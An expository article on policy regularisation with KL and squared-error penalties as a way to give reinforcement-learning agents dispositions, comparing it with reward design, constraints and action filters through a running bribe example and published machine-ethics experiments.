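# Policy regularisation as a way to give reinforcement-learning agents a disposition

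## What policy regularisation changes in an agent's training

Policy regularisation is a technique in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer describes a behaviour as a set of action probabilities and adds to the training objective a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from that description. The task's own rewards stay the same. Researchers first used such penalties to make learning faster and more stable. Since 2022, a group centred on the University of Agder in Norway has used them to give agents a character, such as a preference for right turns or a reluctance to take bribes. The group calls this affinity-based reinforcement learning. Developers of language models use a closely related penalty to keep a model near its starting version when they fine-tune it with a reward.

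### The ordinary training objective

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives a *state* (the information that describes its situation), takes an *action*, and gets back a *reward* and the next state. The reward is a single number, and the *reward function* is the designer's rule for calculating it. The agent's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a poker player's policy might be to fold a weak hand 80% of the time and bluff with it the other 20%.

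An agent is trained to increase its *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Designers usually discount later rewards. *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Maree, 2023), the doctoral thesis that sets out the Agder method at length, multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.60 to the return. Policy and environment both involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs, and the training objective is the average, or expected, return. The training algorithm adjusts the policy (in practice, the weights of a neural network) in small steps to raise that average.

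Basic reinforcement learning trains an agent only to maximise expected return, so it does not distinguish between two policies that earn the same return, even if one earns it honestly and the other by fraud. Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, call this form of reinforcement learning "purely utilitarian" because it relies entirely on the reward function.

This literature often uses the computer game *Papers, Please* as an illustration. The player is an immigration officer who earns a salary for correct decisions on entrants' documents, has a family to feed and keep warm, and is sometimes offered a bribe. In a version reduced to one decision, the officer either accepts a bribe, for a reward of 1, or refuses it, for a reward of 0, and then the episode ends. An agent that maximises expected reward learns to accept with probability 1. It would learn the same if the bribe were worth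 0.01, because any positive difference in reward makes always accepting the best policy.

### Adding the penalty

Policy regularisation needs a second set of action probabilities to compare the policy with. This is the *prior*, π0. Let the officer's prior be 0.1 for accepting and 0.9 for refusing. The usual measure of how far the policy has moved from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

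KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π0(a) )

For each action a, take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the prior's, then average these logarithms using the policy's own probabilities as weights. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The objective for a single decision becomes

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)

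where E[r] is the expected reward and β, the penalty weight, sets how much a nat of departure costs in units of reward. For the officer, with β = 1, five possible policies compare as follows.

| Probability of accepting | Expected reward | KL from the prior (nats) | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.105 | −0.105 |
| 0.1 (the prior) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.511 | −0.011 |
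| 1 | 1 | 2.303 | −1.303 |

Accepting every bribe was previously the best policy and is now the worst of the five. Never accepting a bribe also does badly. The prior describes an officer who takes one bribe in ten, so an agent that takes none also departs from it, and earns no reward to make up for this.

Training settles on the best policy, which accepts with probability 0.232. Let p be the probability of accepting. Without the penalty, the objective J rises with slope 1 all the way to p = 1. With the penalty, the slope is 1 − β · ln(odds of accepting ÷ prior odds), where the odds are p/(1 − p) and the prior odds are 1 to 9. At p = 0.1 the logarithm is zero and the slope is still 1, so training raises p. At p = 0.5, with β = 1, the slope is 1 − ln 9, about −1.2, so training lowers p. The slope is zero where the odds of accepting are e/9, or 0.302, which is a probability of 0.232.

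There is a general formula behind this. Korbak and colleagues' *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximises the penalised objective as

π*(a) = π0(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In the bribe example, accepting gets 0.1 × e = 0.272 and refusing gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Z is their sum, 1.172, and 0.272/1.172 is 0.232. The Bayesian reading in the title is that the prior is a belief about how to act, the exponentiated reward is evidence, and π* is the updated belief. The evidence multiplies the officer's odds of accepting by e.

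*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of the proof. Substituting π* into the objective gives J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only best policy. For the officer, β · ln Z is 0.159, the figure in the table.

In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017), Schulman and colleagues work through the same one-step case, known as a bandit problem, and note that rescaling the rewards can replace the penalty weight. Only the ratio r/β matters, so an officer offered a bribe of 10 with β = 10 behaves the same way as one offered a bribe of 1 with β = 1. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

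Most tasks have more than one step, so an action matters for what it leads to as well as for its immediate reward. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) sums the discounted rewards and subtracts a discounted KL penalty at every step. As in the officer's case, the solution is the prior reweighted by an exponential, but the long-run value of the action, net of future penalties, replaces the one-step reward. If the officer expects a bribe to lead to dismissal next week, the exponent includes that loss. Nobody can compute these values exactly in a sizeable task, so the algorithm has to estimate them, and the resulting policy may differ from the ideal one in the formula.

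### From faster learning to character

The oldest version of the idea uses a uniform prior, in which π0 gives every action the same probability. The KL penalty is then a constant minus the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, so the penalty rewards the agent for acting randomly. (Maree and Omlin's 2022 paper, discussed below, prints the entropy without its minus sign, which reverses the bonus if the formula is taken literally.) With a uniform prior and β = 1, the officer accepts the bribe with probability 0.731, because only the entropy bonus counteracts the bribe's reward.

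Researchers proposed the entropy bonus for practical reasons, not moral ones. An agent that settles too early on the first thing that works never learns whether something else works better. According to Tirumala and colleagues, the bonus keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single choice, improves exploration, and makes the policy more robust to disturbances in the environment.

Later work used priors that favour some actions over others, still to speed up learning. Maree credits Galashov and colleagues (2019) with generalising the entropy bonus to a KL penalty whose prior varies with the state, explicitly to improve convergence. Tirumala and colleagues train agents on several related tasks with a shared prior that has no information about which task they are doing. The prior learns what the solutions have in common, such as how a simulated robot moves its legs, so the agent starts each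 new task with sensible movements. In another family of algorithms, the prior is updated along with the policy and only limits how much the policy can change per update, without necessarily constraining where it ends up.

Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, used regularisation for a different purpose. They write that existing regularisers aim to improve training performance, whereas "our aim is the characterization of our agents' behaviours". To address the problem of explaining opaque agents, they specified a behaviour in advance and trained the agent towards it. The common practice was to train an agent first and then study what it had learned. Their prior was the same in every state, which made it easy to write and for a layperson to read, and their penalty was a squared error instead of the KL divergence. They first trained an agent on a small grid to avoid left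 turns, but the application they had in mind was investment advice to suit a customer's personality.

Not all the claims made about earlier uses of policy regularisation apply when it is used to give an agent a disposition. *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (2022) states that policy regularisation is never detrimental to the convergence of learning. That may be fair for a mild entropy bonus, but an agent can converge on a policy that earns less reward. When the prior describes a character, this is often intended, as when the regularised officer gives up about three quarters of the bribe money. Vishwanath and Omlin, who used the same method four years later, expect an extremely heavy penalty to hinder learning the rest of a task. The 2022 paper also describes the method as decoupling learned strategies from the expected reward. Maree's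 thesis uses the phrase "partially decoupled", which is more accurate because the reward is still in the exponent.

### Why virtue ethicists took it up

Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into software, has drawn mostly on two theories. In deontology, whether an act is right depends on rules and duties, which a programmer can write as constraints. In consequentialism, it depends on the act's results, which a programmer can write as a reward. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts with a person's character. Honesty and courage are lasting traits that people acquire by practising them and by imitating others who have them. On this view, an honest officer is one we can expect to refuse the next bribe, not just one who has refused bribes in the past.

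Virtue ethics' emphasis on practice made reinforcement learning seem well suited to it. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), by Berberich and Diepold, argues that utilitarianism shares reinforcement learning's goal of maximising but has no account of learning, while virtue ethics has room for both maximising and learning. Yet Berberich and Diepold left the ethics in the reward, and said the major challenge was to specify exactly a "eudaimonic" reward signal, named after Aristotle's word for flourishing. Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) uses such a signal. Its algorithm reinforces the virtue that produced an action when the action raises the eudaimonic value, and punishes that virtue when the value falls.

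In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) proposed encoding virtue in the regularisation penalty. They worried that people would mistake learning frameworks of this kind for consequentialism, and thought that something besides the reward function had to motivate virtuous behaviour. A prior suits this purpose because it describes a tendency directly. For the officer in *Papers, Please*, they give the example of an action distribution that favours honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5%. They do not assume that the agent understands bribery or families, and they set aside whether a machine could have virtues in the human sense.

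Vishwanath and Omlin extend the comparison by treating the prior as a role model. They also liken the agent's compromise between prior and reward to Aristotle's golden mean, the right amount of a quality between two vices. I think "role model" is a fair description of a prior, but I don't think the compromise resembles the golden mean.

Comparing a prior to a role model is fair, but the comparison with the golden mean is harder to defend. The officer's 0.232 does lie between the prior's 0.1 and the reward-maximiser's 1, but its position depends on β. It would be 0.451 with β = 0.5 and 0.109 with β = 10, and the mathematics doesn't determine which β gives the right amount of honesty.

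Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) favour the method, but in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* they question whether any such design can avoid reducing all its ethical guidance to one scalar reward. The penalised objective is also a single number, and β sets the rate at which the agent trades money against honesty. If maximising a number makes an agent utilitarian, the regularised officer is utilitarian too. However, regularisation makes that number depend on how the agent distributes its choices as well as on what those choices bring in.

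### A disposition that one can test

Stenseke treats dispositions as probabilistic tendencies to act in a certain way. This makes them measurable, but the definition is too broad, since every trained policy is a collection of such tendencies, including that of an officer who takes every bribe. Ghasemi and Crowley also require durability, in the form of "relatively stable habits that hold up when incentives, partners, or contexts change".

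Together, the two give a usable definition. An agent has a disposition to refuse bribes if, after training ends and its policy is fixed, its probability of refusing stays above a stated level across a stated range of situations, including some it did not meet in training. The tester has to state the level and the range beforehand, or almost any result will pass. "Met in training" refers to the *training distribution*, which is the set of states, incentives and partners that the agent encounters while it learns, and how often it encounters each.

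The formula for π* therefore describes the agent's behaviour only in training, and whether the agent behaves as wanted elsewhere is a separate question. Suppose that the officer, who learned with bribes of 1, is now offered 3. If the designer retrains the agent with the larger bribe and the same prior, the formula applies and the new officer accepts with probability 0.691, because the larger reward outweighs the prior. If the designer leaves the trained policy alone, the penalty no longer applies, because it was part of the training objective. What the officer does then depends on what the network learned. A network that does not receive the size of the bribe as an input will go on accepting with probability 0.232. A network that does receive it was trained only on bribes of 1, so its response to a bribe of 3 is an extrapolation.

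The penalty may help here. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that when the prior has no access to some information, the pull towards it favours policies that rely less on that information, and that this may help in settings the agent has not seen. On this argument, an officer whose prior does not depend on the size of the bribe would come to ignore it too. Ghasemi and Crowley go further and expect regularised policies to stay close to the preferred behaviour as incentives, partners or contexts shift, but they propose a research programme and report no experiment on this. They propose to check by reversing an agent's incentives or replacing its partners after training. A good result in training cannot replace that check. Two networks may both refuse a bribe of 1 with probability 0.768, while one of them accepts every bribe of 3. If no bribe of 3 came up in training, both have the same value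 of J.

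## Deciding between a penalty on the policy and a change to the reward

A simpler way to get an honest officer is to fine it for every bribe. With a fine of 1.5 on a bribe of 1, accepting earns −0.5 and refusing earns 0, so ordinary training produces an officer that always refuses. This is reward design, and it needs neither a prior nor a new training objective. Policy regularisation is worth using only if it does something a fine can't. The Agder papers claim that it at least partly frees the learned behaviour from the reward. For the KL penalty, most of that claim fails, because most of the penalty can be rewritten as a reward in a few lines of algebra.

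### The reward inside a KL penalty

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the KL divergence splits into two sums:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · ln π(a) − Σ π(a) · ln π0(a)

The first sum is the policy's entropy, H(π), with its sign reversed. Putting this into the penalised objective gives

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0) = E[ r + β · ln π0(a) ] + β · H(π)

The right side is a different reward plus an entropy bonus. The designer fixes the term added to the reward, β · ln π0(a), before training. It acts as a penalty that is zero for an action to which the prior gives probability 1 and grows without limit as the prior probability falls towards zero.

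For the officer with β = 1, accepting is now worth 1 + ln 0.1, or −1.303, and refusing is worth 0 + ln 0.9, or −0.105. An agent trained on these two rewards alone always refuses, so the fine implied by the prior would be enough on its own to stop this officer from taking bribes. It still takes some only because the entropy bonus raises its probability of accepting to 0.232, the same as before.

When bribes are large, the entropy bonus has the opposite effect and makes the officer accept less often. Without the bonus, the officer switches from never accepting to always accepting once the bribe passes ln 9, about 2.2. The bonus makes this change gradual, so the officer accepts half the time at 2.2 and more often as the bribe grows.

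The same rewriting works at every step of a longer task, as long as the penalty counts towards the return. Maree and Omlin note that soft actor-critic, a common training algorithm, already includes an entropy bonus. A developer who uses it can therefore install a KL prior through the reward function, by adding β · ln π0(a) to the reward and setting the weight of the entropy bonus to β. The best policy is then the same as it would be under the KL penalty.

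The squared-error penalty in the Agder papers can also be split into a second reward and an incentive to spread out. Expanding the square gives each action a bonus of 2λπ0(a)/M, where M is the number of actions, and subtracts (λ/M) · Σ π(a)², which is larger when the agent concentrates on a few actions.

### What a fixed reward cannot express

A fixed *Markov* reward can't give the agent an incentive to mix its actions, because it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on how often the agent would have chosen something else. Suppose accepting earns A, refusing earns B, and the agent accepts with probability p. The expected reward is pA + (1 − p)B, which is a straight line in p. It is highest at one end unless A = B, in which case it is flat and accepting with probability 0.232 is no better than always accepting. The same holds in longer tasks. If the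 best policy mixes two actions in some state, both must have the same long-run value there, so a policy that always takes one of them does equally well. The entropy term turns the line into a curve with a single peak, so a mixed policy can be the only best one.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour the designer wants. An officer that takes 23% of the bribes it is offered is unacceptable if it should refuse them all. When one answer is always right, the entropy bonus is a drawback because it rewards the agent for varying its answers. It is different for an agent that should drive as people do, because people's driving varies and the designer wants to copy that variation too.

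Some changes to the reward cannot alter the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a formal method of *reward shaping* in 1999. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes it as adding feedback to the reward so that an algorithm finds the optimal policy sooner. In the potential-based form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′.

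Suppose that refusing a bribe takes the officer to a state called "clean record" with a potential of 10, and that all other states have a potential of 0. With γ at 0.95, refusing earns an immediate bonus of 9.5. One step later the officer leaves that state and receives a penalty of 10, which discounting reduces to 9.5, so the two cancel. In general, the discounted bonuses and penalties over a run add up to −Φ of the starting state whatever the agent does, provided the potential at the end is zero. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

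Reward designers usually want their changes to leave the best policy the same. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists this invariance as a desirable property, along with being interpretable and informative. Invariance makes sense when the original reward already describes the right behaviour and learning is just slow. It defeats the purpose when the aim is to give the agent a disposition, because an officer that would have learned to take bribes still learns to take them, perhaps sooner. Work on machine ethics often uses "reward shaping" for any adjustment of the reward, including fines that do change the best policy, so the term doesn't guarantee invariance and the formula is worth checking.

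There are also aims that no Markov reward can express. For example, the officer might be allowed to treat everyone strictly or everyone leniently, but not to treat one group of applicants strictly and another leniently. If a reward makes both "always strict" and "always lenient" optimal, then both actions are optimal for each group, so being strict with one group and lenient with the other is optimal too. Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that some sets of acceptable policies fit no Markov reward for reasons of this kind.

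A prior doesn't help here, because its penalty also scores each state separately. The usual fix is to add memory to the state, such as how the officer treated the previous applicant. Either a reward or a prior can then encourage consistency.

### Whether the agent foresees the penalty

The identity above assumes that the penalty is part of the return, so that the agent takes future penalties into account when it chooses where to go. Consider an officer that first picks a desk, with no penalty on that choice and no discounting. The archive desk gives a certain reward of 0.2 and involves no bribes. The border desk leads to the bribe decision with β = 1, which has an expected reward of 0.232 but is worth only 0.159 after the penalty. An officer whose return includes the penalty picks the archive, while one that counts only the reward picks the border.

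A designer may want an officer to avoid temptation, but the same kind of avoidance causes trouble in other tasks. If heavy traffic forces a car to depart from its cautious prior, an agent that foresees the penalty has a reason to take a longer route to avoid the traffic, even though the prior was only meant to govern how the car behaves on the road.

Maree and Omlin chose the other arrangement. Their algorithm trains two networks for each agent: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the return from an action. The critic learns from the task reward and its own estimate for the next step, neither of which includes the penalty. The squared error appears only in the actor's loss, the quantity its training minimises. An officer trained like this would pick the border desk. Its critic learns that the officer will later turn down most bribes, because it evaluates the officer's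 actual policy, but its estimates leave out the penalty.

A penalty added to the reward propagates back through the critic's estimates and changes earlier decisions, whereas a penalty in the actor's loss acts only on the current decision. In a task with many steps, the two can therefore produce different agents, even with the same prior and weight. The claim that policy regularisation frees behaviour from the reward holds only in this sense.

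In the paper's equations, the penalty compares the policy with the prior in each situation. The pseudocode, however, puts a bar over the actor's output, as it does over the critic's estimates when averaging them across a batch of stored experience. If the bar means an average here too, the penalty compares the prior with the agent's *average* behaviour. This matters for a disposition because, on that reading, an officer that takes every bribe on Mondays and hardly any on other days could match a prior of 0.1 without penalty. Under the equations, that officer would be penalised heavily.

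### Limits and separate objectives

A designer who knows how much of something is too much can use constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward subject to a limit on some measured quantity. If the officer may accept at most 5% of bribes, the best policy accepts exactly 5%, whether the bribe is 1 or 3. A fixed fine can't reproduce this, because the officer always accepts if the fine is less than the bribe and always refuses if it is more, and all policies are equally good if the two are equal. Many constrained algorithms therefore adjust the fine during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit.

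Maree and Omlin say that constraints serve to avoid certain conditions, while regularisation promotes desired behaviour. They also count it as an advantage that their prior needs no expert knowledge of the states, which holds for a prior that is the same in every state. Their distinction between constraints and regularisation is weaker, because a prior that gives left turns a probability of zero discourages left turns as much as it promotes other actions.

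Ghasemi and Crowley object that rules written as constraints become brittle in ambiguous cases and produce compliance without building habits. Their proposed architecture still starts with a hard filter for non-negotiable limits. A second component then chooses between a policy trained for virtue and one trained for good outcomes. The architecture is a conceptual framework, and they have not trained a system based on it.

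Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps rewards separate, for example one for money and one for honesty. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, and someone has to choose among them. For the officer, every probability of accepting from 0 to 1 lies on the front, so dominance rules out none of them.

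*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) changes the reward so that ethics takes priority over the agent's own goal. In the paper's example, an agent finds rubbish blocking its way to work. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hurt another agent, or lose time by carrying it to a bin. The method combines a reward for the agent's own goal and a reward for civility into a single reward, under which the agent behaves ethically and pursues its goal within that limit. The guarantee that it will do so assumes that ethical behaviour is possible in the environment. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the agent on the combined reward.

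A KL prior does not provide such priority unless it gives the unwanted action a probability of exactly zero. The designer can calculate how much more reward accepting must bring than refusing for the officer to accept half the time. This is β times the logarithm of the prior odds of refusing, or 2.2 in the running example.

Reward design can also express values that are awkward to write as a prior. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi replace the payoffs of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with moral rewards. In these games two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. A "kindness" agent receives 5 whenever it cooperates. A "deontological" agent loses 5 if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. Either value could equally well be written as a prior, since each specifies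 what to do in a given state. An "equality" agent's reward instead depends on how even the round's payoffs are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they are equal only if both players make the same move, and the agent has to move before it sees what its partner does. A prior for equality would therefore have to include a prediction of the partner's move, whereas the reward can be calculated from the payoffs after the round.

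Ghasemi and Crowley's doubt about compressing all ethical guidance into one scalar reward applies to much of this. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compress it deliberately. Ghasemi and Crowley add that if the reduction is unavoidable, the fault may lie in standard reinforcement learning rather than in the design of particular algorithms. They also note that moral objectives usually share no common scale, so a combined reward depends heavily on how the designer scales each part, just as regularisation depends on β. A cap works better because the 5% limit holds however much the bribe is worth.

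### Experiments that compare the two

None of the experiments below compares a KL or squared-error penalty with a matched change to the reward. The closest evidence concerns *policy shaping*, a method that Byrd traces to Griffith and colleagues (2013). Policy shaping combines the agent's action preferences with a second model's when the agent chooses an action, and most versions have no penalty in the training objective.

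Many of these agents subtract a score c from the estimated value of a bad action and then choose with a softmax, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Subtracting c therefore divides the bad action's odds by the exponential of c. A prior in the actor's loss with β = 1 has the same effect, so the evidence from these agents bears on policy regularisation, particularly the version that leaves the penalty out of the critic's value estimates.

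Two studies each used a single model of moral judgement to adjust one agent's reward and another agent's choice of action. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. Their "normative prior" is this classifier, not a prior in the sense of π0. For two of their agents, they multiplied the task reward by the classifier's score for the chosen action. For a third, they instead multiplied the policy's raw action scores by the classifier's scores.

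The results depended on the game. In one, a superhero can stop a bank robbery quickly by violence or slowly by persuasion. The two reward-based agents almost always took the peaceful route, but the policy-shaped agent did so less consistently, partly because the classifier misjudged some descriptions of peaceful actions. In another, a post-office clerk loses reward every time it stops to help somebody. The reward-based agents hardly ever helped, while the policy-shaped agent helped often and earned about 40% of the highest task score observed.

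Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the reward for good behaviour was too small to make up for the clerk's losses. The formula points to a more basic problem, because helping earns no task reward and multiplying zero by any score gives zero. A fixed bonus for helping would have avoided this, so the clerk experiment is evidence against multiplying rewards but only weak evidence about reward design in general. The researchers also tried adding the classifier's judgement to the training loss, the variant closest to a penalty in the objective, but those agents generally struggled to converge.

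Byrd ran the comparison in a simulated stock market. The unwanted behaviour was spoofing, or misleading other traders about demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. A neural network learned to recognise spoofing from a trader's last twenty actions. Byrd scaled down one agent's profits when the network detected spoofing and, for another agent, scaled down the value of each candidate action before the agent chose.

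| Trading agent | Mean detector output | Mean profit ($) | Mean result for traders who read the order book ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Detector scales the reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Detector re-ranks the actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |

Re-ranking did slightly better on both counts, but the two methods differ much less from each other than either does from no guidance. The last column is more worrying, because the traders whom spoofing hurts lost nearly fifty times as much to the guided agents as to the agent that could not cancel orders. Byrd concludes that the guided agents stay profitable without learning to spoof, and some of these losses may reflect legitimate profit from a wider choice of actions. They may also reflect manipulation that the detector misses, since the same detector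 both trained and graded the agents. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises.

Both studies also multiply where they could subtract a penalty, which is risky when an action's estimated value is negative. If the value is −2 and the detector classifies the action as spoofing with complete certainty, Byrd's formula raises the value to 0 and makes the action *more* likely. Subtracting a penalty or using a prior never has this effect.

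Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues later built a larger benchmark for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). They annotated the source code of 25 text adventures from the 1980s and found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert walkthroughs were immoral. Their agent combines ordinary value learning with a classifier that recognises immoral actions. They report that it behaved less immorally throughout training and made no less progress in the games.

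A later test of the same agent was less favourable. In *Patronus*, Sagar ran it on five of the games. It completed 5.00% of the game on average, against 6.55% for an agent with no moral guidance, and did slightly more harm per unit of progress. Sagar's own agent completed 6.29% and cut the harm to about a third of the unguided level, but it had an advantage because the same labels on the games' annotated scenes determined both its penalties and its score. Sagar also found that a labelling error in one game produced most of this agent's apparent gain in *good* deeds. The comparison suggests that the quality of the moral judgements matters at least as much as where they enter the algorithm.

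Even the human labels are uncertain. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to judge 210 annotated situations from the same benchmark, and they agreed with the original label of good or bad 67% of the time. Before their own agent starts learning the game, the researchers train a small language model to propose actions, giving less weight to examples that a moral-reasoning model rates as bad. The agent then chooses freely among the proposals, with no change to its reward or policy. They report 4% better task performance than the previous best and 25% less frequent harmful behaviour than strong alternatives. An action that the language model never proposes has zero probability, however much reward it would bring. Neither a reward penalty nor a prior of 0.1 can reduce an action's probability to zero.

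All of these methods act during training, but in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) adjusted the agent's policy after training. They averaged the trained agent's action probabilities with those of a moral classifier, which had weight α. They tested this on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for harm, deception and power-seeking. They compared it with an "artificial conscience" that subtracts a harm penalty from the agent's action values during training.

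| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward only | 29.67 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience in training | 27.65 | 106 |
| Classifier after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Classifier after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues say their method gives superior alignment. The table supports this only narrowly for overall violations. The artificial conscience removed most of the excess violations and kept 93% of the points. Averaging at α = 0.5 removed a few more violations but lost nearly half the points, and at α = 1 the agent played no better than chance. A likely reason is that an agent trained with the penalty can learn other ways to score, while one corrected after training keeps pursuing rewards it is no longer allowed to collect.

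The later correction does better on single behaviours. An agent steered only to avoid killing, at α = 1, scored 50 for killing on the same scale, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience. The correction also needs no retraining, so a user can adjust or reverse it at any time.

### Conditions that favour each method

The bribe example shows how differently the methods respond to incentives. The table gives the officer's probability of accepting after training with a bribe of 1 and after retraining with a bribe of 3, with nothing else changed.

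| Method | Bribe of 1 | Bribe of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | 1 | 1 |
| Fine of 1.5 for accepting | 0 | 1 |
| KL penalty, prior 0.1, β = 1 | 0.232 | 0.691 |
| Cap of 5% on accepting | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Filter that removes the option | 0 | 0 |

Changing the reward is better when the designer cares about results, such as equality between players, and can assign them a numerical value. It also suits cases where one action is always right and the largest temptation is known in advance, because a large enough fine then produces complete compliance. Its weakness is the sudden switch in the second row, where the officer stops being honest altogether if the designer underestimates the bribe.

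A penalty on the policy makes sense when the designer can say how an agent should act but would struggle to say how much reward it should lose for each departure. The designer may, for example, have a rough frequency in mind or an existing policy to imitate. A penalty also suits behaviour that should be varied. The designer has to accept that a large enough reward will gradually wear down the disposition. Counting the penalty in the return suits an agent that should avoid situations where it would act out of character, while keeping it in the actor's loss suits one that has to work in those situations.

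If the designer can measure the behaviour and some amount of it is clearly too much, a cap is safer than either a policy penalty or a reward change. If no amount is acceptable and the designer can recognise the action before the agent takes it, removing that action from the agent's options is safer still. Correction after training is mainly for agents that are too expensive to retrain or whose users want different settings. The MACHIAVELLI results suggest that it can halve the agent's performance.

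## Writing the prior that describes the wanted behaviour

We have not yet explained where the officer's prior of 0.1 for accepting a bribe and 0.9 for refusing comes from. In a real task, a designer has to supply such probabilities for every state the agent can reach. The designer can choose a few by hand, write a rule that calculates them, learn them by training on related tasks, get them from a language model, or fit them to records of what people did. The later methods in this list tend to produce priors that can express more but are harder to interpret.

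### Fixed action frequencies

The simplest prior is a global affinity, like the one Maree and Omlin used. It is a single, easily read list of action probabilities that applies in every state. Vishwanath and colleagues give the example of a delivery van in Manhattan that favours right turns over left turns for safety, even when this makes the route longer.

The list works for the van because a right turn means much the same thing at every junction. It works less well for the officer in the simplified *Papers, Please*, whose eight actions include rejecting a bribe, feeding the family and heating the home. A single list would give some probability to rejecting a bribe when nobody has offered one, and it couldn't make the officer heat the home more often when a relative falls ill.

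Vishwanath and Omlin tested fixed lists of probabilities as priors in a program based on *Fog of Love*, a board game in which two players in a relationship repeatedly choose among three options. One list gave option 1 a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. This prior describes a preference for the first option rather than a character trait, because the program fills the three options at random, so option 1 may be the gentle choice in one scene and the harsh one in the next.

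A fixed list can still contain useful knowledge. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019), an agent learned such a list while training on 30 first-person games with 648 possible actions. The list came to favour moving forward (about 70%) over moving backward (about 10%), and the agent did better than one with a uniform prior. The gain vanished with the usual, smaller set of actions, which people had already picked to favour forward movement. The learned list had replaced human knowledge about which actions are worth trying.

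### A rule that picks the favoured action

Vishwanath and colleagues proposed letting the prior depend on the state. For example, the officer might consider bravery half the time when a relative is sick, and more often when the relative is dying. A sizeable game has too many states to write a list for each by hand, so Vishwanath and Omlin wrote a rule for *Fog of Love* that determines the favoured option in each scene.

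In their version of the game, each player has goals for traits such as gentleness, and a goal of 30 points for satisfaction with the relationship. Each option can raise or lower several of these scores by a point. The rule deals with one trait at a time:

1. Look up the agent's goal for the trait. If the goal is zero, return no preference.
2. Compare the goal with the trait's current value. If the agent has already reached the goal, return no preference.
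3. Otherwise, go through the options in order and return the first one that moves the trait towards the goal.
4. If none does, return no preference.

The favoured option gets a prior probability of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each. When the rule returns no preference, the penalty apparently does not apply to that scene.

In the paper's example, the agent's target gentleness is +5. Option 1 lowers sensitivity, option 2 raises gentleness but lowers satisfaction, and option 3 raises satisfaction. The rule returns option 2, so the prior is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). A policy of (0.32, 0.05, 0.63) is far from this prior, with a mean squared error of 0.167. More than half of that error arises because the agent rarely picks option 2.

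The rule does not count the point of satisfaction that the agent loses by choosing option 2. The game's reward does count it, if it treats satisfaction like the traits, adding a point for each change towards a goal and subtracting one for each change away. Option 2 then earns 0 and option 3 earns 1, so the prior works against the reward here. In many scenes the two agree, because both compare the sign of an option with the sign of the agent's goal. The rule is nearly a copy of the reward restricted to one trait.

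This limits what the *Fog of Love* results can prove. An agent that becomes gentle under this prior has received much the same information about gentleness from both the reward and the penalty. A harder test would use a trait that the reward leaves out or punishes.

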